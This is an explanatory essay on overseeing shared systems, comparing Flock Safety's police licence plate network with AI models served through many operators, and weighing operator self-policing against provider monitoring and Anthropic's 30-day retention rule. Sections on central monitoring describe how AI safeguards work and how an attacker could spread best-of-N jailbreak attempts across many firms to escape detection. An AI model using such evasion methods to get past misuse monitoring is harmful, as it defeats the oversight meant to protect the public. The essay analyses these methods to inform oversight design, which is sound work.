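# Oversight of a Powerful AI System or Database Shared by Thousands of Organisations

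## How one system comes to serve thousands of organisations

Oversight of a shared AI system or database means finding out who uses it and for what, and stopping uses that break its rules. This is manageable when one organisation owns the system and employs everyone who uses it. It is harder when one company runs the system, thousands of separate organisations pay to use it, and each of those gives access to its own staff or customers. A licence plate database open to thousands of police departments works this way, as does an AI model that software firms build into their products. The company that runs the system knows which accounts are active but often not which people are behind them, and each organisation knows little about users other than its own, so nobody sees all the use. Those who run, use and criticise these systems disagree about who should oversee them. Some would leave it to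 each organisation, and some to the company that runs the system. Others favour restricting access beforehand or letting outsiders read the records.

The *provider* is the company or body that runs the shared model or database. An *operator* is an independent organisation, such as a police department or a software firm, that gets access from the provider and passes it to its own people or customers. The *end user* is the person or program that searches or sends a request through an operator. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, uses nearly the same terms. It calls those who build on Anthropic's platform "operators" and the people who interact with what they build "users".

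*Access sprawl* is growth in the number of people, programs and organisations with access beyond what anyone tracks or reviews. It can happen without a break-in, when a new detective gets a login, a neighbouring department asks to share data, or a programmer creates a key for a test. Each grant may be sensible at the time, but sprawl develops when nobody checks them later. The police in Pittsboro, Indiana, entered into 3,968 sharing agreements for a licence plate system that they had used 17 times in the previous 30 days, according to *Public Policy vs. Private Sharing*, a page on Have I Been Flocked?, an advocacy website that collects police search logs.

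Systems reach this size mainly because joining is cheap and easy. *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (Javadi, Cloete and colleagues, 2020) describes how this works for AI. Many firms want AI features but lack the data, computing power or expertise to build a model, so a provider rents them a ready-made one and charges by the request. A firm can start with a few clicks, and the provider stays fairly "hands-off" about what its customers build. Flock Safety, an Atlanta company whose roadside cameras photograph passing cars and read their plates, grew in a similar way. It offered quick-start leases that small-town police departments could afford, at around $3,000 per camera per year, according to The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool for stalking* (August 2026). Flock also let customers search one another's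 cameras, so each new customer made the product more useful to the existing ones.

Three controls govern access to any such system. Authentication establishes identity by checking that a person or program holds a valid account. Authorisation determines what that account may do. Logging records use in an *audit log*, which shows who made each search or request, when, and with what stated reason. An officer who looks up a former partner's car usually passes the first two controls, because the account is real and the job comes with permission to search. The log then holds the only trace of the misuse, and it can help stop misuse only if someone reads it.

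### The path of a licence plate search

A detective looking for a stolen car logs in with credentials that the department's leaders chose to issue. Since the start of August 2026, Flock has required a second proof of identity besides the password, according to *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (Langley, 2026), a post by the company's chief executive. Both the department and Flock can now tie the session to a named account.

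The detective types a plate number or, without one, a description such as any white minivan with bumper stickers. The search doesn't require a warrant, but the detective must state why it is being made in a box called the *reason field*. Flock Safety's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025) describes this field as a drop-down menu of reasons with a free-text space for a case number. Langley promises to make case codes compulsory for police by the end of 2026, except in emergencies. The software can require an entry, but the officer chooses the wording, and The Washington Post found many searches where the reason given was a single word, such as "investigation".

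The next step is to set the search's range, which can be the department's own cameras or its *sharing network*, the set of operators that have opened their data to one another's searches. Administrators choose in advance whether to share with individual departments, every department within a chosen radius, their whole state, or nobody. Flock also runs a separate pool called National Lookup, in which police can search for a complete plate number across the cameras of every other department that has joined. Flock has switched this off in states such as California that forbid sharing across state borders. Once a department has opened its cameras, others can search them without asking its approval each time, and it learns of the searches afterwards from a log.

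Flock records each search in more than one log, and the logs differ in what they reveal. *How to Request Audit Logs*, published by Have I Been Flocked?, describes three of them.

| Log | Who can open it | Officer's name | Plate | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organization Audit | The department that ran the search | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Network Audit | Each department whose shared cameras the search covered | Asterisks | Asterisks | Yes |
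| Public audit | Anyone, if the department publishes one | A user code at most | No | Usually |

If an officer looks up the same car every night for a month, the officer's own department can see the pattern, because its log has both the officer's name and the plate. A department two states away, whose cameras supplied some of the sightings, sees thirty entries from a named police force and cannot tell whether they concern one car or thirty. Flock has the widest view. In June 2025 the company announced that it had audited every search on its plate readers for attempts to locate women seeking healthcare, which required access to every department's records. The driver would learn of the searches only if a public records request or a site that collects logs revealed them.

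The logs also have gaps. The University of Washington's *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025) found discrepancies between Flock's audits and other documents, and concluded that independent researchers could not establish how far local departments in Washington state were exposed to searches by other Flock users.

### The path of an AI request

A request to an AI model can pass through an intermediary. For example, when a customer of a legal software firm asks the firm's assistant to summarise a contract, the customer is the end user and the firm is the operator. The firm can see the text and, if it makes people log in, who typed it. OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, its guide for developers using its models, recommends that operators make users register, and notes that asking for a credit card or ID card lowers the risk further. The operator decides whether to follow that advice.

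The firm's application then sends the text to the provider with an *API key*, a secret string that lets a program use a model over the internet and identifies the account to charge. (An API, or application programming interface, is the channel through which one program sends requests to another.) The key identifies the firm's account but not the person using it, which is also why a thief can use a stolen key. An operator can attach a *safety identifier* to each request, a scrambled label that stays the same for each user, so that the provider can tell end users apart without knowing their names. OpenAI recommends these labels but does not require them. If an operator omits them, even ten thousand customers would appear to the provider as one account.

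The provider checks the key and confirms that the account may use the requested model, then runs the model and returns the answer. Its machines process the whole text to do this. The contract determines what the provider keeps afterwards. According to OpenAI's *Your data* in November 2026, the company by default keeps logs, which may include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days. Some approved operators have *zero data retention* (ZDR), an agreement under which the provider does not keep their prompts or the model's answers after processing a request. These operators also take responsibility for ensuring that their users follow OpenAI's policies. Flock, by contrast, promised in 2025 to keep every search and the reason for it permanently.

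Sometimes an operator gets a model through a cloud marketplace instead of directly from the company that made it. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, runs one called Bedrock. In November 2026, AWS's *Data retention* listed three Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, for which AWS keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days and may have people review them. Anthropic requires that review as a condition of access but does not receive the text. If automated checks suggest a violation, AWS may email the address on the operator's account to ask for an explanation, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. AWS knows the account holder, but only the operator has much chance of identifying the end user.

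### Flock's size and what sharing does to risk

In August 2026, about 7,000 of the more than 17,000 law enforcement agencies in the United States were Flock customers, according to Security Management's *Clocking Flock*. The same month, The Washington Post reported that Flock had 140,000 active users, more than 120,000 cameras in over 6,000 communities, and 20 billion plate scans a month. If nearly all the users work for the police, each police customer has about 20 users on average. The Post's camera figure came from Flock, but Security Management wrote that the company does not disclose how many cameras it has. It cited an estimate of more than 100,000 by DeFlock, a volunteer mapping project.

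The network may have shrunk since. Some municipalities have cancelled their contracts, and on 2 December 2026 Flock told employees it would lay off around 28% of its staff (Primack, 2026, *Flock is laying off 28% of its staff*).

Each of 7,000 operators could share its data with 6,999 others, which makes about 49 million possible links. Each direction counts as a separate link because an operator can share with another that does not share back. Doubling the number of operators roughly quadruples the number of possible links. An administrator who spent one minute a year on each possible partner would need about 117 hours, or nearly three working weeks.

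The real network has fewer links than that. Flock told Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon that 75% of its police customers had enrolled in National Lookup, according to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). If the same share held among 7,000 customers, the pool would have 5,250 members and about 27.6 million one-way links. A single search can use thousands of these links at once. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, found in the logs that the sheriff's office of Jefferson County, Missouri, ran six searches across 2,853 networks with "employment" in the reason field.

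Suppose each operator has a 0.1% chance each year of a serious misuse that nobody detects. If *p* is that chance and *n* is the number of operators, the chance of at least one such misuse in a year is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This is about 10% for 100 operators, 63% for 1,000 and 99.9% for 7,000. With 7,000 operators, we would expect an average of seven to have such a misuse each year.

This rests on three assumptions, none of them quite true:

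- The 0.1% is an illustration. Nobody has measured the real rate, and the 50 or more officers whom The Washington Post counted as accused or charged are by definition the ones who came to light. At 0.01% the chance of at least one case falls to about 50%.
- Every operator carries the same risk. In reality a force with thousands of officers has more chances to go wrong than a force with five.
- The failures are independent. They probably are not, since the departments use the same software and often the same settings. If failures cluster, a year with none becomes likelier and so does a year with dozens, while the average stays at seven.

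The calculation would be the same for 7,000 departments with separate databases, but sharing changes whose data the person misusing the system can reach. Under these assumptions, if a town keeps its cameras to itself, only its own officers can misuse them, and the yearly risk is 0.1%. If it opens them to 3,968 partners, Pittsboro's number, there is a 98% chance that at least one partner has a serious undetected misuse that year. That misuse may not involve the town's drivers, but it happens at an organisation that can look them up and whose staff the town neither hired nor trained.

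Eric Atstupenas, general counsel of the Massachusetts Chiefs of Police Association, told Security Management that the weakest policy in a wide network governs its data. Suppose a city requires a case number from its own officers, reads its logs every week and forbids immigration searches, but shares its cameras with a county that does none of this. The city's rules apply only to its own officers, so county officers search the cameras under the county's practices, and a driver who passes them has, in practice, only the county's protection. Adding careful partners would not raise that level of protection, because the county would still have access, and another careless partner could lower it.

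Departments do not always know that they have made this choice. Atstupenas said that broad sharing is the default on some platforms, and he pointed to a police chief who had not known that his department had joined a nationwide lookup. The University of Washington researchers found that the Border Patrol had access to the networks of at least ten police departments in the state that had not explicitly authorised that access. They also found "side door" searches, which do not appear in a count of sharing links because an agency with access runs them on behalf of federal immigration officers.

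A provider can weaken the effect by attaching rules to the data. In June 2025 Flock began blocking searches of Illinois cameras when the stated reason contained certain terms. In August 2026 Langley announced a filter that lets a city limit other agencies' searches to chosen types of case, such as stolen vehicles or missing persons. Such rules apply wherever the data is shared, but they depend on the reason the searching officer enters.

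### Where the comparison between a database and a model fails

A plate search returns stored facts about a car, and so usually about a person. The log records the target of each search, and an investigator who doubts a search can check whose car it was, whether the case number exists and whether the officer worked on that case. A single entry may be enough to expose a lie if, for example, the investigator knows that the plate belongs to the officer's ex-wife.

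A model does open-ended work, and a request to it often has no target to look up. A request to find the weak points in a piece of software reads much the same from the engineer who maintains it and from someone who plans to break in. Javadi and colleagues noted a similar problem with much simpler systems, where one customer may use an object recognition service to run a warehouse and another may use it for video surveillance. Harmful uses are harder to distinguish with today's models, because a long task can consist of many steps that are each harmless. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) states that harmful intentions often become clear only when someone views several interactions together. Anthropic's *Covered Models* gives the same reason for keeping data on its most capable models, and its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds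 that the most sophisticated misuse can spread over several sessions and accounts. Both companies were defending their own monitoring plans, but the warehouse example suggests that the problem is real.

The difference is one of degree. A single plate search marked "investigation" is not very informative either, and Flock's logs now have a column for text prompts, so the database is becoming a little more like an AI model. Still, lessons from police logs about checking a single entry against a case file will apply poorly to AI, while lessons about who reads the logs and who has the power to act on them should apply better.

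The 49 million links have no counterpart among software firms that build on the same AI model, because sharing a model does not give one firm access to another's customer files. The firms share the model's abilities instead. A careless operator in the Flock network exposes other operators' data, whereas a careless operator of an AI model gives a would-be attacker another route to the same model, perhaps after stricter firms have turned that attacker away. The people harmed may have no connection to any of the firms involved.

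## The view that each operator should police its own users

Many police leaders, and until recently Flock itself, have held that the organisation that gives people access to a shared system should also monitor their use of it. On this view, the provider's job is to supply good tools and a reliable record. *Building Better Communities with Flock Safety* (Ulevitch, Langley and McMahill, 2024) called this providing "tools, not takes", and said that Flock trusts its customers to handle local questions about data. Langley put it more bluntly in 2025, when he said "No one elected me the police chief of America" in a Forbes interview quoted by The Washington Post.

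AI companies hold a weaker version of the view. Under *Claude's Constitution*, an operator that accepts Anthropic's usage policies takes responsibility for ensuring that Claude is used appropriately on its platform. Operators with zero data retention take similar responsibility under their agreements with OpenAI. Both companies also do some monitoring themselves, so they delegate less than Flock did.

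### The argument from local knowledge

If an officer looks up the same car every night for a month, Flock can count the searches, but the count is the same whether the car belongs to a burglary suspect or to the officer's ex-wife. A sergeant can open the case file, check who was on duty and ask the officer to explain.

The operator also knows the local law. Security Management noted that a search that is routine in one state may be illegal in another, and the rules keep changing. Jim Sheehan, who helps write policies that more than 500 New Jersey agencies follow, told The Washington Post that he was helping to revise the state's plate reader standards for the third time since 2010. Flock has police customers in 49 states, and Chris Colwell, a Flock executive, told Californian agencies in *Update to California Agencies from Flock Safety* (February 2026) that they could tailor the system to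 each jurisdiction's laws and policies.

Operators also have powers over their users that the provider lacks. Flock, for example, can close an account but cannot discipline a police officer. Eric Atstupenas, the lawyer for the Massachusetts police chiefs, told Security Management that a department that detects misuse should suspend the officer's access, investigate, and refer the officer for prosecution if the conduct broke the law.

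Confidentiality gives operators another reason to keep the provider out. The plates that detectives search can reveal whom they suspect. Flock's standard terms of August 2026 classify customer data as the customer's confidential information, according to *Building on Trust*, a post by its chief legal officer (Haley, 2026). Flock also removed a clause that had let it disclose this information when a government agency requested it to prevent imminent harm, so the customer now makes that decision. A law firm that handles clients' secrets has much the same reason to want zero data retention from an AI provider.

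Finally, supporters of this view think that no provider can prevent all misuse. "We're not going to change humans," Langley told The Washington Post. Flock Safety's *What Happens if a Law Enforcement Officer Misuses the Flock System?* (2026) points out that officers have also misused criminal records and driver databases, some of which are more sensitive than plate data. On this argument, a provider should be judged by whether misuse leaves a permanent record that can be traced to a named person.

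Flock adds that misuse is rare, and David Ulevitch, a partner at its investor Andreessen Horowitz, called the known cases "an infinitesimally small number". The Washington Post counted 46 cases involving Flock, about one for every 3,000 of its 140,000 active users, but that count includes only cases that came to light. Flock told Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri that it does not keep "a single consolidated count of confirmed customer misuse", according to TechSpot's *Flock is finally requiring police to have a real reason before searching* (2026). It said its customers decide whether a search was justified. Because Flock leaves that judgment to thousands of separate departments, it cannot show how rare misuse is.

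The argument from local knowledge applies less well to AI systems than to police databases. A police department employs its end users and can dismiss them. A software firm's end users are often paying customers it doesn't know, and if it closes an account, the customer may find another firm that offers the same model. The firm still tends to know more about its users than the provider does, since the provider may see only an API key.

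### Contracts and settings

Flock Safety's contracts turn this view into legal obligations. Police departments agree to use the system only for "bona fide investigations" of crime. A county's contract with Flock Safety (2025) makes the customer responsible for "all acts and omissions" of the people it gives access to, and requires it to make reasonable efforts to tell them which rules apply to them. The contract between Flock Safety and Santa Ana, California, forbids shared passwords and generally limits accounts to the customer's officers, employees and agents, who must register with an email address issued by the customer. These restrictions make it easier to trace a search to a person. The clauses on responsibility establish who is accountable for misuse once it is found, but someone still has to check for it.

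Flock tightened its standard terms on 21 August 2026. They now expressly forbid using the system to stalk or harass anyone, and Flock may suspend a user or a whole customer when it reasonably suspects a violation. Previously, it had to establish the violation. Haley notes that the new terms do not alter contracts that customers negotiated separately, so Flock's power to suspend may differ between departments.

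Within the contract, the department's administrators make most of the choices. They issue logins, choose sharing partners, set how long to keep data and decide whether to publish a page about their use of the cameras. More than 1,500 agencies had published one by August 2026, according to Langley. Flock also sets some limits. In August 2025 it said it would label federal agencies as a separate type of user and stop adding them to statewide or national searches. But Flock Safety's *Ensuring Local Compliance* still let each department decide whether and when to share its data.

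The provider's product design also influences these choices. Flock lets an agency search nationwide only if the agency agrees to share its own data. Senator Wyden of Oregon wrote in November 2025 that this probably explains why most of Flock's police customers had joined National Lookup. A department that doesn't share its data gives up a useful search tool, so its decision depends on more than a local judgement about privacy.

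### Audit Assistance

Until 2026, a department that wanted to check its officers had to read the audit log by hand. Flock called this process "manual, tedious, and reactive" when it announced a replacement (Georgia CEO, *Flock Safety Introduces Audit Assistance*, 2026). The new tool became generally available on 16 April 2026, at no extra cost.

Audit Assistance runs continuously and looks for searches that differ from the agency's usual pattern. According to The Washington Post, it flags repeated searches for one vehicle and searches by off-duty officers. It also flags an officer's searches for the same plate under several case numbers, according to Techlicious (2026). The software notifies supervisors, who review the searches and record their decisions, but it cannot show whether the officer had a good reason.

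Major Hudson Bull of the Fairfax County police in Virginia, who helped test the tool, praised it for keeping searches in line with "our department policies". He sees the software as supporting local control. Langley has said that reviews of the tool's alerts were associated with several arrests. But if the tool compares searches with the agency's own habits, careless searches may look normal in a department where many officers make them.

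### The changes of August 2026

On 13 August 2026, Flock announced that it would make several optional safeguards compulsory for police and change some of its default settings. The table combines Langley's announcement with two later accounts of progress: Flock Safety's *What Flock's Privacy and Security Updates Mean for Private Sector Customers* (2026), from 1 September, and TechSpot's 24 September report on the letter to Hawley.

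| Change | Status | What still depends on the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor login | In force for all users since the start of August | Who gets an account, and when to close it |
| Seven-day default retention | In force for new police customers | Whether to adopt it or choose another period |
| Limits on partners' searches by type of offence | Apparently available to police by September, but not to private customers | Whether to set limits, and which offences to allow |
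| Mandatory Audit Assistance | Due by the end of 2026 | Whether anyone investigates the alerts |
| Automatic lockout | Still in development in late September | Whether to restore the user's access |
| Mandatory case codes | Due by the end of 2026 | Whether anyone checks the codes and the emergency exceptions |

Multi-factor login closes a gap that Wyden had criticised. Flock confirmed to Congress in October 2025 that it supported multi-factor login but did not require it. This protection does not prevent misuse by officers with valid logins, and the department must still close the accounts of people who leave.

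Langley justified Flock's new seven-day retention default by saying that police make over 90% of searches without a full plate within a week. But existing customers keep their current retention periods unless they opt in. As an incentive, Flock offers those that adopt seven days a free "Evidence Mode", which preserves data for an active investigation. Departments can also ask to keep all data for up to a year if an elected official or governing body approves. Flock told Hawley that about 3% of police customers keep data for more than 30 days. EFF's *Too Little, Too Late* (2026) called the new default the most consequential of the reforms, but stressed that it is optional.

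The offence filter extends a city's control to searches by outsiders, which supervising its own officers could not do. However, the city has to set the filter and then rely on the reason an outside officer enters.

The planned lockout is the biggest change from the old arrangement. When an officer's activity meets Flock's criteria for abnormal behaviour, the system will suspend access until an administrator has reviewed the activity. Until now, the software has left any action to a supervisor. The department will still make the final decision, and an administrator could restore access after only a glance. A *false positive*, meaning a legitimate search flagged as misuse, would also do more harm, because a detective could lose access in the middle of an investigation.

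Rankin and Lauer (2026) report in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better ...* that the case codes will have to come from the department's own records system, and that Flock will flag emergency searches that skip this step. EFF had already objected in 2025 that an officer could reuse a real case number for an unauthorised search. To catch that, someone in the department has to compare the search with the case.

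Flock also sells to businesses and homeowners' associations, which are exempt from most of these requirements. They do not have to use Audit Assistance, lockouts or case codes, but they do have to use multi-factor login.

### The least careful operator

The main objection to self-policing is that the operators least likely to use an optional safeguard may be the ones that most need it. When The Washington Post published its investigation in early August 2026, about one in four agencies had turned on Audit Assistance, a free tool designed to catch abuse. On 13 August, Langley put the figure at more than a third. Even at the higher figure, over 4,000 of Flock's roughly 7,000 police customers may not have been using the tool. Some of them may have read their logs carefully by hand, but making the safeguard free and easy to switch on was not enough to get most departments to use it within four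 months.

Critics doubt that compulsion will solve the problem. The Institute for Justice (2026), a law firm that is suing Norfolk, Virginia, over its cameras, argues that understaffed auditors cannot review records effectively. In a small police force, the person in charge of oversight may also be the one misusing the system. Georgia authorities arrested Michael Steffman, the police chief of Braselton, in November 2025 on charges that included stalking and misuse of plate readers. He died before a trial. The woman he was accused of stalking asked The Washington Post, "who do you turn the chief of police in to?"

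The objection is stronger when police forces share a system. Defenders of local control usually argue that a community chooses its own police policy and can change it, but a city's residents cannot vote in the neighbouring county whose officers search the city's cameras.

Langley has responded by making the tools compulsory while leaving departments to judge what the tools find. In August 2026 he told CNN that Flock had "a responsibility, maybe an obligation even" to set the standard, a clear shift from his position a year earlier. Duffy's *Flock rolls out new police auditing and accountability controls following surveillance concerns* reports that he also wants states to require audits and software that detects unusual behaviour across all police technology. State law can bind a department that ignores its vendor's advice. Thirteen states already require police to audit plate reader use,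 according to New York University's Policing Project. In Missouri, an executive order from Governor Mike Kehoe requires monthly audits, according to Lartey's *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech* (2026).

This version of the view is better because it no longer relies on every operator volunteering. Chuck Wexler, who heads the Police Executive Research Forum, a think tank, told Rankin and Lauer that he still expects the right balance to come more from department policy than from anything Flock changes. Atstupenas advises supervisors to check stated reasons against case records, audit at random times, and look closely at searches for the plates of officers' relatives and former partners. Flock cannot make supervisors do this work well, even if it requires departments to switch on its alerts.

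Flock can now suspend a customer on reasonable suspicion, which could help when a department fails to police its own users. But if the department never reports its own failures, Flock would have to find grounds for suspicion elsewhere. It could wait for victims and journalists to come forward, or it could examine the department's searches itself, which is the job it had said belonged to the police.

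## The view that the provider should monitor every operator

A provider can examine the activity of all its operators together, so it does not have to wait for them to report misuse. Suppose someone wants an AI model to help write malicious software, and each rewording of the request has an independent 1% chance of getting past the model's safeguards. After 300 attempts, the chance that at least one has worked is about 95%. A software firm may notice if all 300 come through it, but the attacker can spread them over 30 firms. Each firm then receives ten similar requests, which could easily come from a customer struggling to phrase a question, and only the provider receives all 300.

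A provider can also protect every operator at once, because an improvement to its model's filter reaches all of them, including careless ones. Self-policing lacks this advantage. When Flock offered police departments a free auditing tool, most left it switched off for months.

The argument applies to police databases too. In 2025 Flock audited every customer's searches to find any aimed at locating women seeking healthcare, which no single department could have done. AI companies have taken central monitoring further, and their customers have resisted it more.

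### Signs of misuse in usage patterns

Javadi and colleagues proposed an early version of this monitoring in 2020, when a typical AI service recognised faces or translated text. They pointed out that providers already count requests to bill for them, so some of the necessary data exists. A provider could also analyse the content of requests and answers.

If a provider can foresee how customers might abuse a service, it can look for signs of that abuse. For face recognition, Javadi and colleagues suggested several:

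- A high rate of requests, many faces in one image, or many different faces over time may indicate surveillance of a population.
- Repeated attempts to find one person in images from different places may mean that a customer is tracking that person.
- Protest placards in images that also contain many faces may mean that a customer is identifying demonstrators.

They proposed looking for unusual behaviour to catch abuses that nobody has foreseen. A provider can compare a customer's behaviour with its own past and detect, for example, a sudden rise in its use of face recognition. Only the provider has the data to also compare customers with one another, on the assumption that most of them behave properly. This could reveal a police department where careless searches are so common that they look normal in its own records.

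Javadi and colleagues meant these signals as reasons to look more closely. None of them proves misuse, since a stadium and a secret police force may both submit pictures of crowds.

They also foresaw two legal problems in Europe. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, a provider that monitors its customers probably becomes legally responsible for the personal data it examines. For especially sensitive data, such as health records, it would probably need explicit consent from the people concerned. But those people may be strangers in a customer's photographs, and the provider can't find out who they are without first processing the data.

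The other problem was liability. The EU's E-Commerce Directive shielded companies from liability for illegal material that they stored passively and unknowingly. It was unclear whether AI services qualified, but if they did, active monitoring could remove that protection. A provider might therefore prefer not to look for misuse. Javadi and colleagues thought that a law requiring providers to monitor could ease the consent problem, because the GDPR allows some processing of sensitive data in the public interest.

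### From a single request to a ban

The largest AI companies already monitor in several layers. The first is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that check each request as it arrives. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, its classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. If a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user receives a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and acknowledged that some of the flagged requests were harmless.

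Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats the safeguards, without finding one. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent all universal jailbreaks. It aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely. Detecting them requires looking beyond single requests.

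The second layer is therefore automated review of stored traffic, and companies differ in how much they store. In November 2026, AWS kept all Bedrock traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. For most OpenAI models, it kept only the traffic that a classifier had flagged. If each step of an attack looks harmless, the classifier may flag none of them, and nothing from the attack is stored for later review.

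Providers also link accounts that belong to the same person. When OpenAI bans someone, it may close their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). That post concerns ChatGPT, where OpenAI deals directly with end users. Linking is harder when people use the system through an operator, unless the operator attaches safety identifiers.

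Human investigators then examine what the software flags. At OpenAI, they read the surrounding conversation and consider the user's behaviour over time, because automated systems can miss intent. They may dismiss the case, escalate it or ban the user, who can appeal. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

Cloud companies usually approach the operator first. Google Cloud may ask a customer to explain flagged prompts, and may suspend the customer if the behaviour is severe or continues. AWS may suspend a customer for failing to answer its questions.

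Some operators can avoid part of this monitoring by negotiating a contract. By default, Google Cloud exempts customers with a master agreement, a separately signed contract, from its prompt logging for ordinary Google models. It may log everything these customers send to Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), one of its most advanced models, but its staff do not review those logs by default. Large organisations seem most likely to have such contracts, so some operators with many end users may receive less human scrutiny than small ones.

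### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic had no stored traffic for operators with zero data retention. On 9 June 2026, it launched Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 and announced that it would require all prompts and answers for both to be retained for 30 days. The two are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and is available only to approved customers.

Anthropic calls the models under this rule "Covered Models". The company itself designates a model as covered when abilities such as software engineering or cybersecurity are substantially stronger than in earlier models and would create elevated risk if misused. Anthropic listed two such models in June and offered no zero-retention exception for either. It added version 5.1 of both Fable and Mythos on 31 August and version 5.2 of both on 9 November, bringing the total to six.

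Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives examples of misuse that may not be evident from a single request. They include state-sponsored espionage, data extortion and "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker keeps rewording a prompt until one version works. The attacker who spread 300 attempts over 30 firms used this method.

The rule affected organisations with ZDR. It changed nothing for consumers or most businesses, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. Forrester, a technology research firm, warned in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) that the rule overrode agreements that customers had negotiated, with no way to opt out. However, customers did have to choose to accept retention before they could use Fable 5. According to AWS, an account set to zero retention would get an error if it tried to use the model. An operator could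 keep ZDR for older models or confine retention to a separate workspace. Anthropic has since offered some customers a temporary exception while it prepares a system that lets them hold the stored data themselves, but 30-day retention remains the default.

### The rule on other companies' clouds

Anthropic applied the rule wherever it offered the models, including through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Otherwise, anyone who wanted to avoid monitoring could have used the same model through a cloud company that stored nothing.

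The change was greatest at Amazon. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* had told customers that Bedrock did not store their prompts and answers or share them with the companies that made the models. To use Fable 5 at launch, customers had to choose a setting that allowed data sharing with Anthropic. AWS warned them that their data would then "leave AWS's data and security boundary".

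Three days later, Anthropic asked AWS to withdraw both models, citing a US government export control directive. The models later returned with the retention rule still in force, but by July Anthropic was telling Bedrock customers that the stored data would stay with AWS. By November, AWS had taken over the human review and said the old sharing setting was a legacy option that shared no data.

Amazon Bedrock protects customers from having Anthropic's staff read their work, but this weakens the argument that one company sees everything. If an attacker splits requests between Bedrock and Anthropic's own platform, Amazon and Anthropic each hold only part of the record.

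The arrangement on Google's cloud is less clear. In November, Google Cloud wrote that customers must enable sharing with Anthropic to use Fable 5, while Anthropic wrote that the stored data stays in Google's cloud. Both statements could be true if Anthropic's software analyses the data there, but it is uncertain whether Anthropic's employees can read it. Google also applies the same logging to some OpenAI models, which were not on the August list in Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring*.

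On Microsoft's cloud, customers with zero data retention (ZDR) needed a separate subscription for the covered models. Microsoft said Claude ran there on infrastructure that Anthropic managed, so Microsoft was less of a buffer between customers and Anthropic than AWS had been.

When Anthropic holds the data itself, its employees cannot read it by default. If automated systems flag something, one of a few approved reviewers may open it, and a log that reviewers cannot alter records the access. Some customers can also obtain logs of this access and control the encryption keys, but the others have to trust Anthropic's own checks.

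Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. Under its general policy for business products, Anthropic may keep flagged prompts and answers for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven years. If the systems flag a customer's text by mistake, a reviewer may therefore see it, and Anthropic may keep it long after the 30 days.

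### Confidentiality and legal duties

Reuters, citing The Verge, reported that within a day of the launch Microsoft had limited its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers examined the rule. According to Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees*, Microsoft worried that flagged material could expose customer data and corporate details to a rival. AI providers often compete with their own customers, as Anthropic does with Microsoft.

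Anthropic answers that it will use the retained data only for safety, and not to train new models. If it keeps that promise, a customer's secrets will not turn up in the next version of Claude, but a competitor's employee could still read a confidential document that the software has flagged.

Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, criticised Amazon's part in the arrangement in Securosis' *AWS destroyed the value proposition for Bedrock*. He argued that companies had valued Bedrock as a neutral intermediary between themselves and AI model makers. AWS's later decision to keep and review the data answers much of this objection, though it does not help customers who want nobody to read their work.

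Other customers feared breaking the law or their contracts. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* explained that European customers would have to revise their data processing agreements and reconsider their legal basis for using the model. American healthcare organisations need a special agreement with companies that handle patient data, but one with AWS might not cover Anthropic. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported in September that financial institutions, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models.

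AWS recommended that customers isolate Fable 5 in its own project and keep other work under zero retention. Anthropic now also specifies which configurations its health data agreements cover. Isolation works well for a company that can separate its sensitive work from the rest, but it is little use to a law firm that wants the best model for reading its clients' files.

The launch also made it harder for operators to control their own staff. InfoQ reported that the data-sharing setting on AWS went live with the models, without advance notice to security teams. AWS had provided a way to block the setting across an organisation but had not publicised it. Security software that monitored the usual Bedrock logs would have missed the change, because AWS recorded it under a different source.

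### Power over customers

Forrester objected that operators now depend on safeguards they do not control. Anthropic decides what its classifiers block and how sensitive they are, so it sets the acceptable level of risk for research and security teams around the world, with little public oversight. Central monitoring protects operators from one another's carelessness, but a mistake by the provider can affect all of them.

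The firm also saw a possible connection between the 30-day rule and a White House framework for sharing advanced models with the government before release. The evidence is weak, since the framework concerns access to models and the rule concerns customers' text. Farris had a more substantial concern about the CLOUD Act, a US law that can compel American companies to hand over data they hold abroad. A provider cannot hand over prompts it never stored, but storing them at AWS does not remove the risk, because AWS is also an American company.

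Wrongful suspension could do more damage under central monitoring than under self-policing. If a police department wrongly locks out one detective, others can still search, but if an AI provider suspends a software firm because of one person's requests or a false positive, all the firm's customers may lose the service.

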